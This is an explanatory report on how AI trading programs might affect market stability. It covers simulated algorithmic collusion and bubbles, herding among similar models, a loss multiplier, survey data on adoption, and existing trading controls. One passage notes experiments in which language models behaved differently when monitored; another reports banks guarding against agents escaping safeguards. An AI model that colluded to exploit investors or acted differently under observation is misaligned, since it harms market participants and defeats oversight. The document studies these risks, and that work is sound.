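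Neither study establishes that hedge funds made the bubble bigger. Griffin and colleagues found that independent investment advisers and mutual funds actively put the most money into technology, so prices might have risen almost as far without the hedge funds. In the 1990 model, the speculators' purchases set off the feedback buying, whereas a fund that joins a rise already under way may only profit from it. However, the optimistic view of AI trading depends on the assumption that a trader who recognises an error will bet against it, and the evidence counts against that assumption.

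### Programs that learn to leave an error in place

A trader can also profit from a mispricing by correcting it slowly. In the previous section's example, three competing traders sell a million shares each, push the price from 110 to 107, and earn 1 million dollars each. If they acted as a cartel, they would sell 2 million shares in total, leave the price at 108, and earn 1.33 million dollars each. The mispricing would be twice as large as under competition.

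People find such a cartel hard to sustain without talking to each other, because each member gains by cheating. If two of the traders keep to their shares of 0.67 million each, the third does best by selling 1.33 million. The price falls to 107.33 and the cheat earns 1.78 million, which is 0.44 million more than it would earn by cooperating. But if the others respond by competing in later trades of the same kind, the cheat earns 0.33 million less in each than it would have under the cartel, and two such trades more than cancel the gain.

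Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether reinforcement-learning traders would reach the cartel's result on their own. Their simulated market contains noise traders, a market maker who sets prices, long-term investors who ignore news, and speculators who receive information about the asset's value. Q-learning programs play the speculators. The researchers compared the programs' profits with what speculators would earn under full competition and in a perfect cartel. The programs earned more than they would have under full competition, although they could not communicate and nobody had designed them to collude.

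Their method depended on the amount of random trading. When there was little, the programs learned price-trigger strategies. Each held back while the price stayed within a certain range and traded aggressively for a while if it left that range. In the example above, a price of 107.33 instead of 108 would show that somebody had cheated. This works only when there is little random trading, because otherwise random orders could easily have caused the same fall.

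When there was a lot of noise, the programs traded cautiously because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose a program's table values an aggressive trade at 1.00 and a cautious one at 0.80, and random orders then cause the aggressive trade to lose 20. If new experience has a weight of 0.1, the entry for the aggressive trade falls to 0.9 × 1.00 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.10, so the program now chooses the cautious trade. As it experiments less over time, it may never try the aggressive trade often enough to learn that it is usually profitable. A cautious trade is smaller and loses less from the same bad luck, so its entry falls less. The researchers call this "artificial stupidity". When every speculator has the same bias, they all trade cautiously and earn more. Goldstein told Fortune (2025) that "in the long run, it's good for them."

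Goldstein reports that collusion did not appear at intermediate levels of noise. Price triggers need a clear signal and the learning bias needs a lot of bad luck, but a moderately noisy market has too little of both. Where collusion did appear, the market was less liquid and prices reflected less of the speculators' information. This harm is milder than a bubble, but it weakens the argument that competition will shrink every mispricing.

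### Programs that learn to build a bubble together

The programs in the collusion study learn reactively, from what followed each action, which makes it hard for them to discover a plan whose early steps lose money. Suppose a profitable scheme takes four steps, and each step is a choice to buy, hold or sell. A program that chooses at random will carry out the right sequence once in 81 attempts on average. If the scheme needs two programs to choose the right sequence in the same attempt, they will succeed once in 6,561.

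Planning helps trading programs find such schemes. A planning program, which Goldstein also calls a "coupled" Q-learner, has additional structure that lets it anticipate how its current trade will change the situations it faces later, so it can accept an early loss for the sake of a later gain. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2026) puts such programs into a market much like that of the 1990 model. The paper's market has positive-feedback investors, arbitrageurs with limited means to correct prices, and a few informed speculators.

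The limit on the number of speculators matters because, as the lone speculator's profits showed, traders who start a rise can keep some of the gain when they have few competitors. But several speculators also have to cooperate, and Dou identifies two obstacles to this. First, once the price is far above fundamental value, each speculator wants to sell before the others, as Abreu and Brunnermeier's arbitrageurs do, so a plan that suited everyone at the start no longer does. Economists call this time inconsistency. Second, when no large bubble has formed, there is little future profit to lose, so the other speculators cannot effectively punish someone who fails to join in.

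The programs overcame both obstacles without communicating. When good news arrived, they bought together and drove the price up by more than the news justified. The feedback investors bought into the rise. The programs then sold their holdings together, and the price fell back to fundamental value. In Goldstein's charts, the price follows an exaggerated version of the path of fundamental value, and the programs profit at the feedback investors' expense. "Compounded" price-trigger rules kept the programs coordinated. These resemble the price triggers of the collusion study but are more complex, since they have to sustain a sequence of buying and selling instead of steady restraint. Goldstein reports that reactive Q-learning did not produce the same pattern.

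The scheme also works when prices fall. Programs can sell together after bad news, let the feedback investors panic and sell, and then buy the asset back at a low price. Dou calls the result a negative bubble. It may be more dangerous than the upward version, because a price driven too low can set off the loss spirals described earlier.

Dou found that the programs settled on these strategies when feedback trading was strong. This agrees with the 1990 formula, in which the overshoot is small when β is small and grows rapidly as β approaches α. Abreu and Brunnermeier's bubble lasts because traders cannot coordinate their selling, whereas Dou's programs make money by coordinating theirs. The programs' bubble may be shorter, but Goldstein (2026) describes its end as a "crash-like reversal" in the slides for the talk accompanying the paper.

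### Why the victims might not learn

Exploitation can continue only if someone keeps losing money. In the numerical example, the feedback traders lose 100 million dollars on a single piece of news. If Friedman is right, they should eventually change their strategy or run out of money. Supporters of the exploitation view need to explain why neither happens.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) offers a possible explanation, which he calls asymmetric understanding. Economists have long studied asymmetric information, where one party knows a fact that the other does not. For example, the seller of a used car may know that its gearbox is failing, but the buyer knows what a gearbox is and can pay a mechanic to inspect it. Understanding is asymmetric when one party can reliably predict how a second party will respond, while the second party's best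 account of the first is systematically wrong. More information does not help the second party, because it lacks the concepts needed to interpret that information.

Brunnermeier argues that AI may gain this kind of advantage over people. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, including explanations of how investors and institutions make decisions. People cannot read a neural network in a comparable way, since its behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. He illustrates the idea with a 2016 match of the board game Go between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Professional commentators first thought AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was a mistake, and only later saw that it had helped win the game.

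The equivalent in a market would be a series of purchases made to attract trend followers, which investors mistake for a sign of good news. Brunnermeier expects the confusion to affect experienced traders too. Traders who do not understand why a price has moved will hesitate to bet against the move, so fewer will help steady the market. Manipulation is cheapest in illiquid markets. If many programs coordinate without communicating, no single trader is large enough to stand out as the culprit.

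One objection is that the victims can protect themselves without understanding the programs, if they notice that buying after a rise loses money. Brunnermeier's own example of aspirin supports this. Doctors used the drug successfully for seven decades before anyone explained how it worked, because its effects were stable. But he argues that a trading program may adapt once people respond to it, so that a rule of thumb based on past results stops working. On this account, exploitation lasts only if the programs change faster than investors learn.

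The Go example also shows how such an advantage can end. The asymmetry disappeared once the commentators understood the logic of the 37th move. Brunnermeier acknowledges that people keep private, local and recent knowledge that training data may lack. He presents his argument as a speculative look at an extreme scenario and thinks that AI's benefits to finance will probably outweigh such risks. Goldstein is also less pessimistic about human traders than his simulations might suggest. His slides report early theoretical work in which people may still have an advantage over AI in many cases because they can use sources of information that algorithms lack.

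Other AI traders may be a bigger threat to the scheme than its victims, because the asymmetry Brunnermeier describes is between programs and people. A rival program that recognised a bubble could sell short before the others unwound their positions, taking their profit and shortening the bubble. Brunnermeier notes that two AI traders may be unable to understand each other, which would protect the scheme but also make it harder for the programs to coordinate.

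### From simulated markets to real ones

Both studies by Dou and colleagues are simulations. Goldstein explains that economists have no theory that predicts what happens when many learning programs interact, and no data on which traders use which algorithms. Experiments with people always raise the question of external validity, meaning whether people behave in the real world as they do in the laboratory. Goldstein argues that this worry hardly arises with AI subjects, because they "do not know the difference between the two".

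That is true of a Q-learning program, which has only a table of situations and actions. It is less clearly true of LLM agents. Brunnermeier cites experiments in which some advanced language models changed their behaviour when they picked up cues that people were testing or monitoring them. Researchers designed these experiments to provoke such behaviour, so the results do not establish how common it is. They do show that the best trading models may behave differently in the market than in the laboratory.

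External validity also depends on how closely the simulated market resembles a real one. A program that behaves identically in both can still produce different results, because real markets differ from these simulations in several ways that affect the conclusion.

One limit is the time available for learning. When new experience has a weight of 0.1, it takes 44 updates to remove 99% of the initial error in an entry in a Q-learning table, even without noise. A small table with 100 situations and 10 actions has 1,000 entries, so it would need at least 44,000 trades. That takes about 12 hours at one trade per second, but about 175 years at one per trading day. Programs might therefore learn to exploit trends that last for seconds, but analysts' errors about next year's earnings play out too slowly for programs to learn from them in this way. A firm could train its program in a simulated market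 instead. But the simulated rivals and investors would have to respond as real ones do, and the programs in these studies learned to cooperate by training against each other.

The number of traders also matters. Dou's speculators are few, and each new member makes a cartel harder to sustain because the profit from cheating grows relative to each member's share. Unlike the programs in the collusion study, those that Gufler and colleagues tested traded too aggressively when they had many competitors. The two markets differ in too many ways to identify a single cause, but the contrast shows that reinforcement learning does not always lead to restraint. The type of program may matter too, since Brunnermeier cites evidence that Q-learning programs coordinate more closely than language models do.

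The other investors may also change. The feedback traders in the 1990 model follow a fixed rule and never learn from their losses, so the speculators always have someone to exploit. Real trend followers can lose their clients or change strategy, and some may be programs. Banerjee and Szydlowski (2025) modelled a market in which one Q-learning trader faces rational investors. The program's demand depends on its recent returns, so its own trading feeds back into prices and makes them more volatile and partly predictable. A learning program can therefore destabilise prices without a strategy for exploiting other investors. It can still earn a profit, and when the other investors have a strong need to share risk, its presence can leave them better off on average.

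The simulations show that programs can learn to exploit trend followers without being told to. This matters in law because regulators have traditionally looked for communication or intent before treating trading as collusion, and both Goldstein and Brunnermeier want that approach to change. No one yet knows how often programs do this in real markets. Programs that exploit human errors would be expected to buy as prices rise and sell at about the same time near the top, mostly in thinly traded assets with many trend followers. But hedge funds also bought during the rise in technology shares, and they may only have ridden a bubble that others created. To show that programs had helped create a bubble rather than just ridden one, researchers would need records that identify each program's orders and evidence that its purchases caused trend followers to buy.

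## The view that similar AI models will trade alike and deepen crashes

The programs in Dou and colleagues' simulations made money by learning to cooperate. Regulators worry more about model homogeneity, where many trading programs rely on the same or similar models, data or training methods. These programs may all try to sell at once without cooperating, even if each is sensible on its own. Regulators often call this herding, although the programs need not copy one another.

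### How the warning developed

Gary Gensler and Lily Bailey set out the argument in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020), shortly before Gensler became chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, underlies most modern AI. Gensler and Bailey argued that its broad adoption could make the financial system more uniform and interconnected, and that rules written for older methods of analysis would probably be inadequate. They were warning about a mature stage of adoption, which finance had not reached in 2020.

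The Bank of England has since developed the argument furthest. Jonathan Hall sits on its Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the British financial system. In *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) considered neural networks that choose and carry out their own trading strategies. The law firm Ashurst summarised Hall as warning that such programs could make markets "increasingly brittle and highly correlated". Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, reported that Hall told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets, but named herding as a possible one. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reported that by November 2026 Hall was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity.

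In *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra in June, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability said that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly (Breeden, 2026). Breeden added that if agents respond alike to the same triggers, they "could amplify volatility in stress". The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design could cause herding.

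Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr gave a similar warning in February 2025, saying that generative AI could "lead to herding behavior and the concentration of risk", according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's speed presents risks to financial markets* (2025). In November 2026 Barr described traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

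Christine Lagarde, who heads the European Central Bank (ECB) and chairs the European Systemic Risk Board, discussed the subject in early October in the ECB's *Where AI risks meet* (2026). According to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026), Lagarde thinks that most current uses involve limited autonomy, but that agents are beginning to take on more discretion in trading. The article attributes the warning about similar models to the Board's scientific committee, which had published Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2025).

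All these warnings about trading are conditional. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, goes further by describing AI as already contributing to deeper connections between financial firms through common technologies and providers. But its summary links AI agents mainly to cyberattacks and operational failures. On trading, Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information, and warned of greater volatility and pressure on liquidity.

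The international bodies emphasize other risks. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, listed market correlations among AI's possible dangers in 2024. According to the blogger elmerdata, in *AI Is Now a Financial Stability Problem*, the Board's August 2026 letter to the G20 governments concentrates on cyberattacks and does not call autonomous agents a systemic risk. The International Monetary Fund argued in 2024 that AI could make markets more efficient in normal times and more volatile under stress. At Sintra, the Fund's Tobias Adrian discussed the separate risk that investors have overpaid for shares in AI companies. Adrian (2026) concluded that the rise in share prices did not yet look like a classic bubble, because profits had grown too.

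Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87% of the Federal Reserve's survey contacts named AI as a salient risk, but the worries it lists are cyberattacks, the financing of AI and a slowdown in AI earnings. The 87% figure is therefore not evidence that AI traders are alike, although a collapse in AI shares might set off correlated selling by them.

### Where likeness comes from

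Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, describe what an AI trader believes about an asset with a simple equation:

signal = true value + ρ × shared error + √(1 − ρ²) × own error

The number ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how alike the programs are. Suppose 1,000 programs each typically misjudge a share's value by 1 dollar. If ρ is zero, their errors mostly cancel, and the average of their estimates is typically off by about 3 cents. If ρ is 0.6, the average is typically off by about 60 cents, and adding more programs barely reduces the error. Several features of AI trading could raise ρ.

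One possible source of similarity is a shared base model. Few firms can afford to train a large language model, so most adapt one that another company has built. Two agents built on the same model may interpret an ambiguous central bank statement in the same way, even if their owners have had no contact. Different instructions and tools may reduce this similarity, but experiments are needed to measure by how much.

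Different models can still learn from the same data. The whole industry uses largely the same price histories, company accounts and news archives. These contain few crises, so many programs may lack training examples of the same kinds of event. The programs also receive news at the same moment. Meng and Chen cite a typing error that sent shares in the ride-hailing company Lyft up 67% after hours as an example of algorithms responding together.

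Trading programs with different models and data can still trade alike if they are trained toward the same goal. If firms reward their programs for steady monthly profits, the programs are likely to learn to avoid assets whose prices have become volatile. A program that a pension fund rewarded for returns over twenty years might learn to buy those assets.

Risk limits can force funds with opposite forecasts to make the same trades. Suppose a fund may hold no more than $2 million divided by an asset's typical daily price move. When the typical move is 1%, the fund can hold $200 million of the asset. When the typical move rises to 2%, the limit falls to $100 million, and the fund has to sell half its position even if its AI predicts a recovery. Every fund that uses such a rule has to sell at the same time, and replacing their forecasting models would not change this.

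The last reason trading agents may act alike is that they depend on a few suppliers. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) treats this dependence as a threat to stability in its own right. A supplier's failure can remove many traders from the market at once. The Brussels Times reports a recent example from Lagarde's speech. In June 2026 a US export-control order covering two advanced models led their provider to suspend access, and European users abruptly lost both. Access to one returned weeks later. If trading agents had depended on those models, their owners would have had to switch to simpler rules or stop trading, all at the same time.

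### A known human error attracts every model

Programs can also come to trade alike because their forecasts are accurate. In the worked trade, analysts' optimism pushes a share worth 106 dollars to 110. Any competent program can find that error, whatever its design or data. As the programs' forecasts become more accurate, they move closer to the truth and therefore to each other. The programs' positions should be most similar where human errors are best documented.

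The optimistic view relies on this process to close the gap, but the process exposes all the traders to the same risk. In the earlier example, nine competing traders each sell 400,000 shares short, which pushes the price down to 106.40. Each expects to gain 40 cents a share. If lenders force all nine to buy their shares back before the company reports its earnings, their purchases push the price back to 110, and each loses 3.60 dollars a share, nine times the expected gain.

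In a forced exit, a lone trader who sold 2 million shares at 108 would lose 2 dollars a share, the same amount as the expected gain. With N competing traders, the loss is N times the expected gain. Traders who borrow more to make up for the small profit increase the danger.

The pattern may also break, as the unstable slopes for inflation forecasts suggest. If analysts stop overreacting, every program that learned the old slope will hold the wrong position and have the same reason to exit it.

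### From one signal to forced selling

Suppose ten funds each own 1 million shares of a stock priced at 100 dollars, bought with 20 million dollars of their own money and 80 million borrowed. Their lenders require a 20% margin. A bad headline then leads many AI traders to sell a million shares between them. Because they all read the headline the same way, none of them buys, and the price falls to 99 dollars. If half of them had read it as good news, their purchases would have offset the sales.

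Each of the ten funds has now lost 1 million dollars, which starts a loss spiral like the one described earlier. The lender demands more cash, and a fund without it has to sell about 40,000 shares to restore its margin. Together the ten funds sell 400,000 shares, which lowers the price by another 40 cents. That loss forces them to sell more, which lowers the price by about another 16 cents, and so on. Each round is smaller than the last, and the price falls by about 1.67 dollars in total.

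How far the price falls depends on who is willing to buy. Market makers quote prices at which they will buy and sell. When nearly all orders are sales, they accumulate shares that are losing value, and they cannot tell whether the sellers know something they do not. They protect themselves by quoting lower prices or withdrawing, so each sale lowers the price by more. If they also rely on similar models, they may withdraw at the same time.

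| Funds holding the share | Price fall per million shares sold | Next fall for each $1 of fall | Total fall after a first fall of $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $0.04 | $1.04 |
| 10 | $1 | $0.40 | $1.67 |
| 10 | $2 | $0.80 | $5.00 |

A margin spiral makes the fall much worse. If lenders raise the margin from 20% to 25% after the price drops by the first dollar, each fund's remaining 19 million dollars can support only 76 million dollars in holdings. The ten funds then have to sell about 2.3 million shares, which lowers the price by another 2.30 dollars before any further rounds of selling.

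The example leaves out investors with cash who would buy a share that had become cheap. If they act quickly, the spiral stops early. Sellers who trade alike are therefore most dangerous when the investors who would normally buy are slow, short of money or using the same models as the sellers.

Even without AI, investors already use borrowed money to take similar positions. The Bank of England reports that highly leveraged hedge funds pursue similar strategies across many government bond markets. Market intelligence suggests that these funds' forced or voluntary cuts in borrowing helped to raise French bond yields, and so lower bond prices, in 2026. Little of the stress spread to other markets, and trading in British government bonds continued to work well.

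### How AI could speed up a crisis

A margin call can force a fund to sell, but many institutions sell before they get one because they fear what others will do. Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann study this choice in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2024). A financial institution tries to make a profit on most days, but in a crisis it tries to survive. After a shock, it can stay in the market by continuing to buy and lend, or it can run by selling its assets and hoarding cash. Running becomes more attractive as more of the others run, which economists call a strategic complementarity.

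Some invented numbers show how the choice works. Suppose that staying earns an institution 2 million dollars if the others stay and loses 10 million if they run, while running costs 3 million in either case. If p is the probability that the others run, the institution should run when

2(1 − p) − 10p < −3

This is true when p is above 5/12, or about 42%. The institution can switch from buying to selling just because it becomes more pessimistic about the others, even if the value of the assets hasn't changed.

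Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI will reach such decisions much faster than people. If the programs judge a shock to be minor, they will stay invested and may even buy, which calms the market. If they judge it to be serious, each will try to sell before the rest, because the last to sell loses the most. A crisis that used to take days or weeks could then take minutes or hours. If they are right, AI may prevent some small crises but make large ones more severe.

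Similarity between models would strengthen both effects in the example above. An institution that knows its rivals use the same model can treat its own program's output as evidence of theirs. If the output favors running, p is probably close to 1, so the institution should run at once. If it favors staying, p is probably close to zero. It becomes less likely that some institutions will sell while others buy from them, which is how a market with varied opinions normally absorbs a shock.

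The argument explains why a crisis might be fast, but not how often crises will happen. That depends on the goals that firms give their programs and on how well the programs predict each other. A program that misjudges its rivals could pull out of the market after a harmless shock or stay in during a dangerous one.

### Meng and Chen's multiplier

Meng and Chen try to put a number on the amplification. Their central quantity is

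r = φρβ / λ′

where

- φ is the share of institutions that use AI to trade;
- ρ is the likeness of their signals, as in the equation above;
- β is the strength of the feedback from AI predictions to the thing predicted, for example when a forecast moves prices and the next generation of models learns from those prices;
- λ′ is the price impact of an order.

Losses in a crisis are then multiplied by

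M = 1 / (1 − r)

This formula adds up a series of shrinking rounds, as in the selling spiral. If r is 0.5, an initial loss of 100 million dollars causes a further 50 million, then 25 million, and the total approaches 200 million. If r is 0.9, the later rounds are 90 million, 81 million and so on, and the total approaches 1 billion. As r nears 1, small increases in r have a much larger effect on the multiplier. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.55 increases it from 2 to 2.2, but raising r from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it from 10 to 20. At r = 1 the rounds stop shrinking and the formula gives no finite total.

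Meng and Chen estimate that r is between 0.15 and 0.35, which makes extreme losses 18% to 54% larger. They are concerned about wide adoption, high similarity and strong feedback occurring together, and do not argue that AI always increases systemic risk. Without feedback, β and r are both zero, and similar signals make prices more volatile but do not multiply losses.

Meng and Chen's formula describes a different process from the margin spiral. In the spiral, losses grow when each sale moves the price further. In the formula, price impact is in the denominator, so a larger impact makes r smaller. Meng and Chen argue that market makers can partly predict similar AI orders and so react less to each one. This lowers λ′ as adoption spreads and makes r rise faster than adoption. They call this a loss of market depth, but their table of symbols defines λ as the inverse of depth, so by that definition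 AI adoption makes the market deeper. This weakens the claim that the model explains vanishing liquidity. The arithmetic of the multiplier still holds, though Meng and Chen acknowledge that any model of self-reinforcing losses produces the same form.

In their model, institutions might also become trapped into using AI. Fund managers feel pressure to adopt it because their competitors have, and a small increase in that pressure can suddenly tip the market from varied methods to nearly uniform ones. Human analysts then lose skill through lack of practice, and going back to human judgement becomes harder, even if everyone can see that the uniform market is more dangerous.

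### The quantities nobody has measured

Meng and Chen base their estimates on the quarterly reports of share holdings that large American investment managers file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The data cover 10,957 managers from 2013 to 2024, but the filings do not record which model, if any, chose a trade. They infer that φ is about 0.70 from the growing similarity of managers' holdings. This is partly circular, because holdings can converge for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the popularity of a few large technology companies. The estimate also fits poorly with Breeden's description of autonomous AI as confined mostly to lower-risk tasks, unless φ counts any use of AI.

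The paper infers that ρ is about 0.60 from how closely the returns of the institutions it classes as AI users move together, and that β is about 0.28 from how long prices stay away from fundamental value. But Shleifer and Vishny showed that such gaps can also persist because arbitrage is risky and expensive, and Meng and Chen accept that a direct measurement would need an outside event that interrupted AI predictions. With these three values, r falls within their range only if λ′ is between about 0.34 and 0.78, so the size of the multiplier also depends heavily on the price impact.

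In one test, Meng and Chen try to separate the effects of similarity from those of borrowing. If AI users make the same errors in calm and stressful periods, the spread of returns among them should stay about the same. If forced selling drives the losses, the spread should widen, because institutions reduce their debts at different speeds. In stressful periods, the spread was 1.08 times its calm level among AI users, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and 1.41 times its calm level among the other institutions. The result fits their explanation, but they caution that the test is weak because the data are quarterly and include few crises.

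No public data show what share of trades autonomous AI decides, which base models those traders use, how much they have borrowed, or how closely their orders would match in a crisis. The quarterly filings cannot fill these gaps because they leave out short sales and record only what a manager owned on the last day of the quarter. A fund could sell and buy back its entire portfolio during a one-hour crash, and the filing would not show it.

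## The view that limited use and existing rules keep the danger small

Sceptics say that AI chooses very few trades today, while the warnings about collusion and similar models describe markets in which it chooses a large share. They also say that any program that trades must already obey the rules for automated trading. Many think borrowed money and high share prices are more likely than AI to cause the next crisis.

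### How much AI decides today

Programs have placed orders for decades, mostly by following instructions that people wrote. Breeden's description of cautious adoption draws on *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, a private body that brings market firms together to write standards. Practitioners told the board that they mostly use machine learning within larger trading systems, to forecast prices or pick the exchange for an order. Firms use language models for work further removed from placing orders, to write research or turn news into trading signals. The board knew of no firm that used generative AI to trade directly, or that let any AI system trade without human supervision.

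The review uses an imaginary currency dealer to show how the parts fit together. A language model reads news and analysts' reports and produces a signal. Other models use the signal to forecast prices, and a reinforcement-learning program adjusts the dealer's quotes and decides how to carry out orders. A separate layer without AI then rejects any order that breaks a limit on price, size or position.

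The most detailed survey is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), run with the FCA. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 105 firms answered the survey's questions about agents. Of these, 80% used agents to support human decisions, 46% let agents act within fixed rules, and 22% let them act with human approval for some steps. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents for sensitive tasks such as executing trades within the next year.

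Other reports also suggest that AI's role in trading is limited. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of a *Financial Times* article, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, surveyed firms in summer 2025, and its *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) concludes that some had introduced AI into portfolio management and algorithmic trading, but that adoption was uneven. Lyudvig's *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (2026) describes a survey in which nearly half of capital-markets firms had generative AI in production. Traders interviewed for St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (2026) expected the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to protect their jobs for a while.

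Some surveys give much higher figures. CIO Dive cites a June report from the Cloud Security Alliance, which found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. But these figures may include agents that process invoices without supervision, which cannot cause a market crash. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, four of the five most common uses of AI were back-office tasks.

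Ordinary investors could bring agents into the market faster than banks do, but large American institutions are restricting this. According to 中财网's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026), the broker Charles Schwab blocks unauthorised agents that try to log in for a customer. It plans a controlled connection through which outside models could read balances and research but not transfer money. JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America also restrict outside agents. Demand may also be limited. *Three-quarters of UK adults would let AI handle financial tasks* (Ingham, 2026) reports a poll in which few people would let an AI assistant trade their investments.

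### Why low autonomy is limited comfort

Autonomy is a poor measure of the danger from similar models. Bianchi and colleagues' simple rule for switching between shares and Treasury bills uses a model only as an input, in FMSB's terms, but the model's forecast decides every trade. If a thousand funds followed the same forecast, they would all sell on the same day, even if none of them used an autonomous agent.

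The British survey also counts firms rather than trades, so two large trading firms could handle more orders than the other 103 respondents combined. In the previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 87 of the 118 respondents were banks or insurers. If the mix is still similar, the survey reveals little about hedge funds and specialist trading firms. Respondents may also be discreet. Barnes (2026), in *FILS US 2026*, reports that live use of AI in core trading remains limited, but suggests firms may be building more than they admit in public.

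Use could grow quickly. The share of surveyed British firms using any AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026, although different firms answered each time. The Bank of England warned in its July stability report that firms may rely on AI more directly for trading decisions if it starts to beat traditional models in tests.

Regulators would struggle to follow such a change. In the EU, firms' trade reports include a code for any algorithm that made the investment decision, but each firm assigns its own codes, so two funds that use the same language model would report unrelated codes. Many firms also know little about their suppliers' models. In the 2026 British survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of such systems, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, according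 to 凤凰网.

The Bank of England's view of present AI use has barely changed since October 2025, when Hall told parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets. According to Commons, Hall said the Bank's job was to monitor the growth of AI and look for risks it had missed. Maddock-Jones reports in *FCA, Treasury and BoE failing to manage AI risks to financial markets* that parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the authorities' approach in January 2026 for exposing the financial system to "potentially serious harm". The Bank denied that it was waiting to see what happened and said it was already running simulations.

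The Bank of England has become more worried about the future risk from AI agents, but its assessment of the current risk has not changed. *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in April the Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged that firms had not yet deployed agents in ways that posed systemic risk, but that the risk could rise rapidly. Business Quarter reports that in November the committee still considered agents' role in systemically important functions limited. Hall warned about collusion and lost liquidity that same month.

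### Rules that halt the market

Sceptics also argue that financial rules rarely depend on how a trader reached a decision. American circuit breakers respond only to prices, so they work whether people, simple algorithms or language models are selling.

| Trigger | Result |
|---|---|
| The S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m. | Trading in all US shares stops for 15 minutes |
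| It falls 13% before 3:25 p.m. | Trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| It falls 20% at any time of day | Trading stops until the next day |
| A large company's share stays at the edge of its price band for 15 seconds | Trading in that share stops for at least 5 minutes |

The price band usually extends 5% either side of the share's average price over the previous five minutes. It extends 10% for most smaller companies and further for shares priced at 3 dollars or less. Nobody may trade outside the band. In the worst version of the previous section's selling spiral, the price fell from 100 dollars to 95. If that happened within a few minutes, the price would reach the edge of the band, and the pause would give buyers time to arrive and funds time to find cash.

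The bands limit how fast a price can fall, but not how far. Because the average follows the price down, a share that lost 1% every five minutes would never reach the edge of its band, but would lose more than half its value by the end of the trading day. The bands also apply only during normal trading hours, so they could not stop Lyft's jump after the market closed. A halt may also encourage early selling, since a program can avoid being caught in a halt at a 7% fall by selling at 6%. The breakers' performance in past crashes is therefore better evidence of how well they work than their design is.

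### Rules that check each trader

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2010 market access rule makes brokers responsible for orders that they or their customers send to an exchange. Before an order goes out, the broker's system must check it and reject it if it exceeds a preset credit or capital limit, or if it looks like a mistake because of its price or size or because it duplicates an earlier order. For example, if a customer has a limit of 10 million dollars and its program tries to buy 150,000 shares at 100 dollars, the system blocks the order because it is worth 15 million. The rule lets each broker choose its own limits, but the broker must review them regularly and have its chief executive certify the controls every year.

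In the EU, a law called MiFID II covers any firm whose computers set the price, size or timing of orders with little or no human involvement. This definition includes AI traders. The detailed rules, known as RTS 6, impose duties at each stage:

- Before using a new or substantially changed algorithm, the firm must test it away from the live market, and a senior person must approve it.
- Before each order goes out, automatic controls must block prices outside a set range and orders above a maximum value or volume. After a set number of repeated trades, the system must switch a strategy off until a member of staff turns it back on.
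- During trading, the firm's monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. A kill function must be able to cancel all of the firm's outstanding orders at once, on every exchange.
- Every year, the firm must review its systems and test them with twice the highest volume of trades and messages it handled in the previous six months.

FMSB considers these controls effective for current uses of AI because they are separate from the AI. A limit on order size stops a trading model from sending an oversized order even if the model is impossible to interpret. FMSB therefore sees no clear need for separate rules for AI. Firms also have their own reasons to be careful. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reports that some American banks are tightening controls on their own agents to prevent them from escaping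 safeguards.

The EU's AI Act adds little to this. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not trading. The Act also places duties on developers of general-purpose models, whether or not customers use the models to trade.

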